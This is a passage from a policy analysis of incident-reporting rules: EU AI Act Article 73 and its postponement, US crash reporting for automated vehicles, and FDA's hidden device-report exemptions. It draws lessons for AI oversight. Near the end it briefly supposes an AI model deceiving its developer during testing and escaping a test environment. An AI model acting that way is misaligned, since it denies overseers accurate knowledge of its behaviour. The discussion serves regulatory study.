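*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a provider at most 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks EU law in a way that harms people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, and it must investigate the cause.

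If the ranking tool is properly classified as high-risk and its provider discovers on 1 March that it marks women down, the provider has until 16 March to report a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Such discrimination is hard to see in a single decision, so the provider may discover it only by analysing thousands of results. As in California, the deadline runs from discovery, but the Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and authorities can check whether they do.

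On 26 September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the draft explains what counts as a serious incident, includes a reporting template, and describes how Article 73 interacts with reporting duties in other EU laws. The Commission asked for comments until 7 November, and in its *AI Act* (2025) notice it specifically requested examples of overlap with those laws.

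The best argument that the reporting duty is too heavy is that it overlaps with duties under other laws. If a hospital's AI system fails after a cyberattack, the failure might have to be reported under medical-device, data-protection and cybersecurity law as well as the AI Act. Article 73 already removes some of this overlap. For medical devices, and where another EU law imposes an equivalent duty on the provider, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights.

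The argument that the reporting duty is too weak starts with the definition of an incident, which covers only those that lead to harm. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour but a doctor catches it, the provider does not have to report the near miss. The Commission expected its final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026 but apparently has not published it, and publication is no longer urgent now that the duties have been postponed.

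### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 as part of a campaign to "lighten the regulatory burdens on people, businesses and administrations" (*Explanatory Memorandum*). Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July.

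| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Start for Annex III uses, originally 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards and guidance are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for AI in regulated products, originally 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
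| Database entry for self-exempted systems | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to the EU's machinery law |

Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started earlier if the standards had been ready earlier. The negotiators chose fixed dates instead, which let companies plan but guarantee them the longest delay the Commission had suggested.

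The proposal would have removed the database entry, letting providers exempt themselves without telling anyone. They would still have had to write an assessment, but authorities would not have known which providers to ask for one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council both rejected this in their negotiating positions of March 2026. The adopted law calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

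The law removes two items from the entry: the short summary of why the provider thinks its system is exempt, and the list of member states where it sells the system. The entry still includes the provider's name, the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. Dropping the summary saves very little work, since the provider must write the full assessment anyway, and mostly spares the provider from explaining itself in public. A journalist or a rejected applicant can still see that a provider claims its hiring tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not its reasons, and an authority in Portugal can no longer use the entry to find exempted tools on sale there.

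The Omnibus extends some of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and, in general, no more than €150 million in turnover. Both groups can use a simplified form for technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked firms can also run a simpler quality management system, which only the smallest firms could do before. None of this changes when a firm must report an incident, so the relief mainly reduces paperwork without easing the burden of disclosure.

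The change to fines is more harmful. A mid-cap now faces the lower of the Act's two maximum amounts instead of the higher. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum for breaching the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3 million. Suppose that company would spend €300,000 to comply and could avoid that cost by wrongly declaring its hiring tool exempt. At the maximum fine, complying would be cheaper only if the chance of being fined were above 10 percent, up from 2 percent under the old maximum.

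The Omnibus gives Article 73, which covers incident reports, no new start date, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds no one until December 2027, when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk begin to apply. From then, a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will generally report incidents to the EU's AI Office, which will pass the information to the national authority. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and those built into regulated products.

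### Systems sold before the deadline

For some products, the delay will last long past the new start dates. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. This exception was in the original Act, but the Omnibus moved its cut-off date, so it now also applies to hiring tools first sold during the extra 16 months. The provider of a tool that goes on sale on 1 December 2027 may never have to report incidents if the design stays the same, but would have to from the start if it launched the same tool a day later.

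If a provider sells one unit before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt from the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Software changes often, so many commercial products will probably lose this protection within a few years, though the provider will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant.

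### Missing standards or business pressure

The official reason for the delay is that harmonised standards, the technical specifications a company can follow to show it complies, were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A company that had to meet accuracy and robustness requirements in August 2026 would have had to guess what satisfied them. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

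Companies had been asking for a delay on broader grounds. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in an open letter. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. The standards bodies missed their second deadline in August, and the Commission proposed a delay in November. This sequence is consistent with the Commission giving in to business, running out of time, or both.

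The Commission also cited cost savings, estimating that its wider digital package, which also changes data and cybersecurity rules, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Because that total covers the whole package, it gives little indication of how much shortening a database entry would save.

More than 100 civil society groups condemned the package as a rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported simplification in general but wanted to keep the database entry. They argued that abolishing it would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption without good reason. The legislators mostly sided with them on this point.

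The missing standards are a good reason for the Omnibus to postpone the technical requirements, but a weaker reason to postpone classification, registration and incident reports, because providers need guidance for these, not an engineering standard. The Commission was also late with that guidance, since the Act required it to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026 and the draft appeared in May. Legislators could have started the database and incident reports on time and delayed the rest, although some countries would have had no authority ready to receive the reports.

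The arguments for the shorter database entry and the lower fines for mid-caps concern burden, not standards. The machinery change rests on overlap between two laws, and it was contested. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over the list of product laws that includes machinery delayed the deal, which negotiators had expected in late April. AI in machinery will still face some reporting duties, because the Commission must write equivalent requirements, including one based on Article 73, into the machinery rules by August 2028. Lobbying is the likelier explanation for these three changes, but the legislative texts do not record which companies asked for them.

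Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, since the new dates no longer depend on the standards. But if most of the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies will be able to repeat the argument that won the first extension.

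## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required American companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since the summer of 2021, four years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. No other mandatory incident reporting rule for AI systems has been in force as long. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) calls NHTSA's requirement the only national one of its kind.

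NHTSA could start requiring crash reports early because it needed no new law. The vehicle-safety statute lets it "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA used that power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which it served on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It can also use that power to loosen the reporting duty by signing a new version of the order.

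### Who reports, and which crashes

Only companies that NHTSA names in the order have to report. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and fleet operators. According to its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA has told a few of them to stop filing because they currently do nothing that the order covers. The page does not name these companies.

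The order distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving. Driver assistance, or "Level 2", steers and controls speed while a human watches the road, as Tesla's Autopilot does. Automated driving, or Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. Either system counts if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the driver took over at the last moment.

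NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, sets these deadlines:

| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
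| Less damage, in a crash where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, in a crash where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash, which the order defines broadly to include news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company must report even allegations it has not verified. SB 53 has no comparable definition of when a developer has discovered an AI incident.

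A company that fails to report faces a fine of up to $27,874 a day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, the fine for one unreported crash would take almost 14 years to reach the cap. In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, $1.5 million for failing to report how one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian.

By December 2024, the reports had given NHTSA data on more than 2,700 crashes. This data had influenced ten investigations into six companies and nine recalls by four companies.

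### What the amendments changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second, *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), took effect in May 2023 and made slight changes after public comments, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). The third took effect on 16 June 2025 and made much larger changes.

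| | Original order of 2021 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious crashes | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| Tow-away with driver assistance | Reportable | Not reportable on its own |
| Minor damage with automated driving | All reportable | Reportable only in the cases in the table above |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
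| Months with no crashes or new information | Company files anyway | No filing |

Some of these changes save work without losing information. If a car has a camera from one supplier and a radar from another, NHTSA gains little from three copies of the same report. The narrower triggers, however, do lose information. If a robotaxi brakes sharply for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, causing $800 of damage, the operator no longer has to report the crash, even though the robotaxi's software may have caused it.

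NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice asking for approval to continue the reports, defends that choice. NHTSA has read thousands of reports since 2021 and found that those about minor collisions rarely gave it anything to act on. It accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while stationary, but it still receives reports of severe crashes of this kind.

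In the notice, NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the earlier version. Abolishing whole categories of filing accounts for 5,639 hours of the drop. The rest comes from fewer duplicates and NHTSA's assumption that experienced companies file faster. At two hours and about $253 per report, the industry would spend $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies that NHTSA expects to cover. The 12,111 hours saved are worth about $14,000 per company.

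Carmakers have long disputed these estimates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), a trade association whose members make nearly all cars sold in the United States except Teslas, estimated that a first report takes eight hours on average. If every report took that long, the annual cost would be about $9.7 million, or $88,000 per company. In 2026 the association made the better argument that companies must check every crash they hear about to find the few that qualify. Its members sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year from 2018 to 2022 under an older programme. If each claim took an hour to check, the extra work would almost double NHTSA's estimate.

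Some of the amendment can be traced to the 2021 letter. The association asked for a single five-day deadline in place of the one-day and ten-day deadlines, and pointed out that NHTSA already used five days in an order on exploding Takata airbags. It also objected to duplicate reports and to the monthly review of old cases. The agency changed all three in 2025, and says it drew on public comments as well as its own experience. This collective lobbying, mostly about paperwork, took three and a half years to succeed.

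### The proposal to end the order

KSL's *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*, a Reuters story from December 2024, describes a much larger request. A team preparing car policy for Donald Trump's first 100 days recommended abolishing the order, calling its data collection "excessive", according to a document Reuters saw. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars helping to elect Trump. Reuters could not determine whether Musk had any part in the recommendation.

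Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Tesla despised the requirement because it thought NHTSA presented the data in a way that misled consumers. One said that Tesla executives had discussed with Musk the need to push for its removal and had concluded that this would take a change of administration. Rohan Patel, a former Tesla policy chief, argued in MPR News' *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025) that "erroneous data that lacks context" was confusing the public and that Tesla's rate of incidents was low.

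Tesla had more to gain than anyone else from ending the order. It had reported 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data up to 15 October 2024. By January 2025 it had reported more than 1,600 crashes in total, over four-fifths of all reported crashes involving driver assistance. At NHTSA's estimate, those 1,600 reports cost about $400,000 to prepare. Even at eight hours each, they would have cost $1.6 million over three and a half years. Costs on that scale are unlikely to explain Tesla's hostility to the order. Tesla more likely objected to disclosure, and this fits the theory that firms with more to reveal gain more from relief. The reports helped NHTSA build its case for the 2023 recall of Autopilot, and two former NHTSA employees told Reuters that the reports were pivotal.

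Other companies objected for different reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called the requirement burdensome. In 2021 the Self-Driving Coalition, which represented developers of automated vehicles, asked NHTSA to distinguish its members' vehicles from "driver assistance technology like Tesla's", according to FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements*. Its members did not want the public to confuse their record with Tesla's.

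The administration kept the order. It presented the 2025 amendment as part of a new policy that, according to Mayer Brown (2025), aimed to put safety first, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and speed up commercial deployment. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the new exclusions and said the amendment did little about underreporting.

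Tesla probably benefits most from the end of tow-away reports for driver assistance, because it files most of the reports in that category. But it must still report the deaths, injuries and airbag deployments that cause it the most trouble. The amendment looks much more like the trade association's 2021 list than the transition team's proposal, so it is poor evidence that Tesla won special relief.

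### Requests that NHTSA refused in 2026

In May 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked NHTSA to narrow its reporting order further by ending reports on driver assistance, excluding minor damage, and counting a system as engaged only if it was on within five seconds of the crash, the cutoff used in an international rule. It argued that driver assistance was spreading so fast that the order would soon cover most new cars, and that a duty on this scale needed a formal rulemaking.

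NHTSA refused, saying that the driver-assistance reports had informed numerous investigations and that 30 seconds allows for the handover between car and driver, when people can be confused about which one is in control. It also turned down requests to require more, including data on near misses and mileage, and independent verification. Most commenters supported continuing the order.

By its text, the order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025, although Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* gave April 2026 as the expiry date. NHTSA intends to replace the order with a permanent regulation. Mondaq expected a proposal in November 2025, but the agency was still planning one in May 2026. A regulation would be harder to withdraw than an order because NHTSA would need another rulemaking, but the process of writing it gives companies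 another opportunity to ask for narrower reporting triggers.

The order also depends on the White House budget office, which must approve federal information requests, normally for three years at a time. The office last approved the order in March 2023. In May 2026 NHTSA was asking for a "reinstatement", and it acknowledged in its notice that nobody has to answer a request without a valid approval number. A company might have used that gap to argue that it owed no reports. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, a list built from the agency's files, includes Waymo and Zoox crashes from July 2026, so at least some companies kept filing.

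### Redacted narratives and late reports

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly as spreadsheets, but a company can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information. The agency hides a field as soon as the company files a proper request, until its chief counsel rules on the claim. The trade association estimates that a request takes about two hours, so hiding a narrative costs roughly $250. In 2021 the association expected companies to request confidentiality for most reports.

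| Field a company can withhold | What outsiders then cannot work out |
|---|---|
| Version of the automation software | Whether crashes became rarer or more severe after an update |
| Whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for | How often drivers use the system where it was not meant to work |
| Narrative of the crash | The sequence of events, and who probably caused it |

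Suppose a company reports two crashes in the same month in which the car was going straight at 30 miles per hour and hit a cyclist, who went to hospital. In one, the cyclist had run a red light, and in the other, the car's software failed to recognise the bicycle. Without the narratives, the two rows in the spreadsheet look alike, so a researcher counting software failures cannot tell whether to include either crash.

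Outside readers can look for a police report to fill in redacted details, but NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy, which makes the matching report harder to find. State governments get the same redacted version as the public. NHTSA has the full text, so redaction limits outside scrutiny much more than it limits the agency's own oversight.

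Companies differ widely in how often they claim confidentiality. In 2025 Tesla claimed it for the narratives in nearly all of its reports, including those on its robotaxis in Austin, while Waymo let NHTSA publish descriptions of its crashes. Tesla may have real secrets to protect, but withholding the narratives is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the data lack context, because companies can supply that context in the narratives.

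Tesla has also reported late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that the company had filed many reports several months after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. Such delays matter because NHTSA wants the reports while the evidence is fresh.

Redacted crash reports still contain some useful data, because companies cannot withhold the field that records what the car was doing before the crash. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 separate crashes in which automated driving had been on within the preceding 30 seconds.

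### Why the counts cannot rank companies

The published figures allow only a rough comparison of reporting before and after the 2025 amendment. Tesla's 1,600 crashes were over four-fifths of the driver-assistance total, which implies about 2,000 crashes in three and a half years, or fewer than 600 a year. NHTSA now expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, which it says is consistent with the number it has received under the new rules.

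Reports therefore seem to have risen about sixfold although the trigger became narrower. More cars have driver assistance, and companies may have become better at detecting crashes. The first figure also counts crashes, while the second counts reports and includes late reports of old crashes. NHTSA also changed the form and how it sorts crashes by technology. The totals don't show how many crashes the amendment removed from reporting, but the loss among driver-assistance reports may be small, since the trade association says airbag deployment is now the most common reason for a report.

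Comparing companies is harder still, because a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer within moments. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash weeks later from a customer, who may not mention that driver assistance was on, or may never hear of it. An illustration with two invented carmakers shows the effect:

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
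| Miles driven with driver assistance | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 400 | 80 |
| Share the company learns about | All | A quarter |
| Reports filed | 400 | 20 |
| True crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Carmaker A files 20 times as many reports as Carmaker B, but its cars crash half as often per mile. Adjusting for mileage narrows the gap, though A still looks less safe because B does not know about most of its crashes. A carmaker that collects less data looks safer and has less to report, so the reporting order gives carmakers a reason not to improve their crash detection.

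Tesla's complaint is partly fair. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla probably reports a far greater proportion of its incidents than other companies, and that its drivers use the technology more. But the remedy would be for companies to disclose more, such as their mileage and how they detect crashes. The trade association also complains that the data leave out miles driven, yet none of the changes it requested in 2026 would add them.

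Mileage data would be most useful for automated driving, where companies usually have detailed records of every crash. NHTSA declined to collect it, saying that the order exists to find defects rather than produce scorecards and that mileage would add to the burden. A monthly total for each company would add little work to reports that already take 19,208 hours a year. The agency can still demand mileage from a company it is investigating, but outsiders cannot.

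## Reporting exemptions for US medical devices

For almost 20 years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, let some manufacturers keep whole categories of injury and malfunction reports out of its public database. By comparison, a carmaker can ask the government to hide three fields of a crash report. The FDA ended its arrangement in 2019, after journalists exposed it, and released the data, so outsiders can now see what the waivers for individual firms had hidden.

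### What device makers must report

Device makers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions since December 1984, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*. They have 30 days after learning of an event, or five working days if the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, according to MedTech Dive. Importers and hospitals must also report some events, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

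The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers submit more than 95 percent of them, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

The device reporting duty covers malfunctions, which makes it much broader than the AI incident rules. If a surgical stapler jams and the surgeon finishes by hand without harming the patient, the manufacturer may still have to report the jam. California's law would not require reports of most comparable AI failures. The broader duty can give the FDA early warning of problems, but it also produces a very large number of reports. Manufacturers sent 4.4 million between September 2019 and December 2022.

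### Spreadsheets in place of individual reports

Federal rules let a manufacturer ask the FDA to exempt it from any or all of these requirements. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* describes the current procedure, in which the company identifies itself and the device, states what relief it wants and explains why. The FDA decides case by case. It can attach conditions and later revoke the exemption to protect public health.

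The Alternative Summary Reporting programme used this power. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, gives an account of the programme's origins from Larry Kessler, who was an FDA official when it began. After scandals over under-reporting, companies faced possible criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began arriving every month. About 15 people reviewed them, and many reports were so alike that Kessler called the work "mind-numbing". He took the idea of summaries to the FDA's lawyers and to manufacturers.

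A company with an exemption sent the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, but still had to report each death individually. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the programme covered well-known risks of particular devices, which the labelling often already described. Shuren counted 108 exemptions since 1997, though Kessler dated the programme's launch to 2000.

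The workload was a good reason for summaries, which covered about 481,000 events in 2017. To read those one at a time, each member of a team of 15 would have had to finish one roughly every four minutes of the working year, on top of the reports in MAUDE. The idea also came from the FDA, so the programme's origin is not evidence that companies lobbied for relief. Companies' later requests might be such evidence, but the FDA did not publish them. When the journalists asked for exemption agreements under freedom-of-information law, officials estimated that one request would take 22 months.

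The exemptions did not require secrecy. Kessler said the list of exempt devices was public at first, and he was surprised to learn that it no longer was. The FDA's website warned that MAUDE might leave out reports filed under exemptions, according to Health Law Advisor, but doctors could not tell from the warning which devices were affected.

### What the 2019 investigation found

At least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public database since 2016. They involved about 100 devices, including breathing machines and balloon pumps for the heart. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told the reporters he had "never heard anything about it."

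The public figures on surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were misleading. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE after watching a stapler lock up during an appendix operation and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

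The exemption saved considerable work, because a company filing quarterly would have sent four spreadsheets a year instead of those 10,000 reports. If each report took half an hour, to pick an illustrative figure, the reports would have taken 5,000 hours a year. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to take all AI developers combined the same amount of time.

Exemptions also reduced the commercial harm from public disclosure, but only for the firms that used them. Covidien, a stapler maker owned by Medtronic, used exemptions until July 2017. Ethicon, its main rival, said it had not. Anyone comparing the two in MAUDE would have seen most of Ethicon's failures and few of Covidien's. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, said that sales representatives could print out only the public reports to win over a doctor. The investigation did not document a sale won that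 way, but this kind of advantage makes a private waiver worth more to a firm than relief for the whole industry.

The FDA granted two other kinds of exemption, which let companies file a single public report for many patients and send the details to the agency.

| Exemption | What the company filed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative summary | Spreadsheet of known problems, outside MAUDE | Nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions in 2016 |
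| Litigation | One public report, with a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits | 1,175 injuries from pelvic mesh in one report |
| Registry | One public report, summarising cases from a database that tracks patients | 347 deaths linked to the MitraClip, a heart device, in one report |

The registry exemption went further than the original programme because it covered deaths. An FDA spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had created it without public notice or regulations. The exemption shows how easily officials can widen relief once they have a general power to grant it.

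The companies had a reasonable argument for combining registry cases in one report. Registries remove patients' identities, so Abbott, which makes the MitraClip, said it could not always tell whether it had already reported a case. But avoiding duplicates does not require listing hundreds of deaths as one entry.

The litigation exemption is harder to judge. Johns Hopkins researchers pointed out in 2013 that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot was filing very few injury reports. Within months the FDA let the company file one report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some from as early as 2004. The exemption may have been the quickest way to get the overdue information to the FDA, but it added the injuries to MAUDE as a single entry, so a count of entries would have missed nearly all of them.

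### What the FDA did with the reports

The FDA's handling of staplers casts doubt on its defence of the programme as a way to review reports efficiently and act when necessary. Stapler makers filed more than 5,100 reports in the first 28 months, and an FDA official, S. Lori Brown, wrote about the reports in a surgical journal in 2004. Yet the agency did not begin a review of stapler safety until soon after the 2019 investigation appeared. In October 2021 it issued new safety guidance and reclassified staplers to tighten oversight.

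Officials had therefore held much of the evidence for well over a decade. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that they did not examine the spreadsheets closely until other people could ask about them. A misfire can have several causes, and Covidien argued in one lawsuit that the surgeon had used the stapler improperly. Nobody can say how many injuries an earlier review would have prevented.

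The test for an exemption may itself have contributed. The FDA accepted summaries for problems it already knew about, but a known problem can become more common, or prove more common than expected. Kessler expected the spreadsheets to help reviewers spot such increases quickly, but that depended on the FDA checking them, because doctors, engineers and rival manufacturers could not.

### How the programme ended

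The FDA changed the programme before the investigation. From 2017, a company had to file a public "companion" report in MAUDE giving the number of events in each quarterly summary. This added one form a quarter and kept nearly all the savings, so the agency could have published the totals from the start with little extra burden.

The agency also revoked most of the exemptions that year, but it still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In June 2019 Shuren announced the programme's formal end, and the FDA revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes.

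The FDA also posted the data from 1999 to 2019, revealing 5.7 million incidents to the public for the first time, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. The files were awkward to use. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, noted that they came only as compressed files, each covering one year. KFF Health News later reported that they soon featured in a lawsuit. Such litigation is part of the burden of disclosure that the exemptions had spared manufacturers.

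By then a replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, had been running since August 2018.

| | Old programme | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Companies that win an exemption | Makers of any eligible device type, more than 5,600 in all |
| Events covered | Known malfunctions and injuries | Some malfunctions, but no deaths or serious injuries |
| Frequency | Quarterly, half-yearly or yearly | Quarterly |
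| Public record | None in MAUDE until the 2017 companion reports | Summaries in MAUDE |

The replacement is a class exemption, so companies don't need to request their own. The FDA can still require individual reports when a public health problem calls for them.

Device companies helped shape the new programme. They pay fees that help fund the FDA, and they negotiate the terms with the agency every few years. Medtech Insight's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events* traces the programme to a 2016 commitment letter from those talks, which called for quarterly summaries for most devices. Congress had asked for a narrower version in 2007, but the FDA was slow to adopt it, according to Medtech Insight's *MDR Reporting*. The industry negotiated the 2016 terms collectively and the result was published. The most serious events remained under the ordinary reporting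 duty.

### Late and incomplete reports since 2019

Manufacturers' reports remained unreliable after the hidden programme ended. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date the company said it learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. Companies filed 71 percent of the reports within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The other 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates.

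| Event | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Serious injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

The shares are minimums, since some reports without usable dates were probably late too. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million late reports, but about 685,000 of those had missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were confirmed late. Companies reported deaths on time more often, although MedTech Dive notes that reports often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions.

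Becton Dickinson (BD), Medtronic and Dentsply filed 54.8 percent of the late reports. BD, which filed a quarter of the late reports, said its own came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, its poor record partly reflects a search that other companies may never have made. More troubling, all the late reports for one glucose monitor, 7 percent of the total, reached the FDA in the month its maker issued a recall.

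The study shows that a regulator can lose timely information without granting any exemption, although it could not determine why companies reported late. Because it starts after the old programme ended, it also does not show whether reporting improved. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines. Reporters at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA.

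Summary reporting has also returned. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, of every summary report in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025. They found 6,308 reports covering 159,503 events, 91 percent of which involved devices in the highest risk class. Use of summaries more than doubled between 2020 and 2024. Companies filed 55 percent of the reports late, and 57 percent identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 reports the company entered "1" as the number of events, so adding up the entries misses 11,902 other events.

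Kenner (2026) writes in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the FDA continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. The agency's website does say that it grants exemptions for registry data and posts the resulting summaries in MAUDE, but it does not name the companies or devices. The public can now find the summaries, but not the FDA's reasons for allowing them. The 159,503 events average about 27,000 a year, far fewer than the 481,000 under the old programme in 2017, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of report.

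### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Summaries made sense for staplers because surgeons use very large numbers of nearly identical ones, which fail in similar ways. AI developers have few serious incidents to report, and those can differ greatly. Even for the 80 or so incidents cited in California's suit against OpenAI, an official could read a short statement on each in a few days, so the main argument for the FDA's exemptions hardly applies to AI. That argument would be stronger if a state required developers to report every minor escape from a test environment.

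Summary reporting also depends on the regulator already understanding the type of failure. The FDA could look at a device's label and years of earlier reports. An AI regulator has no such history, and a failure that was harmless in one model may be dangerous in a more capable successor. The device system may not suit AI even within medicine. The FDA had authorised 950 devices using AI or machine learning by August 2024, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures problems specific to these devices.

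Medical device failures and AI failures also differ in who sees them. When a stapler misfires, the surgeon using it sees the failure. Many doctors never file a report. In a survey reported in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, 67 percent said they would probably report a harmful event, but only 49 percent thought the average colleague would. Kwazneski could still discover the gap in MAUDE by asking other surgeons. If an AI model deceives its developer during internal testing, the developer's own staff may be the only witnesses. Outsiders may also see the damage without knowing its source, as happened at RubyGems. A secret waiver for an AI developer could therefore be even harder to discover than the stapler exemption, which lasted almost two decades.

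## What the cases show about burden, lobbying and oversight

Among the companies in the eight cases, only medical device makers are known to have won large numbers of company-specific reporting waivers. In the other seven cases, companies and their allies mostly sought industry-wide changes.

| Case | Who sought relief | What they sought | Public or private | Outcome | Information officials lost |
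|---|---|---|---|---|---|
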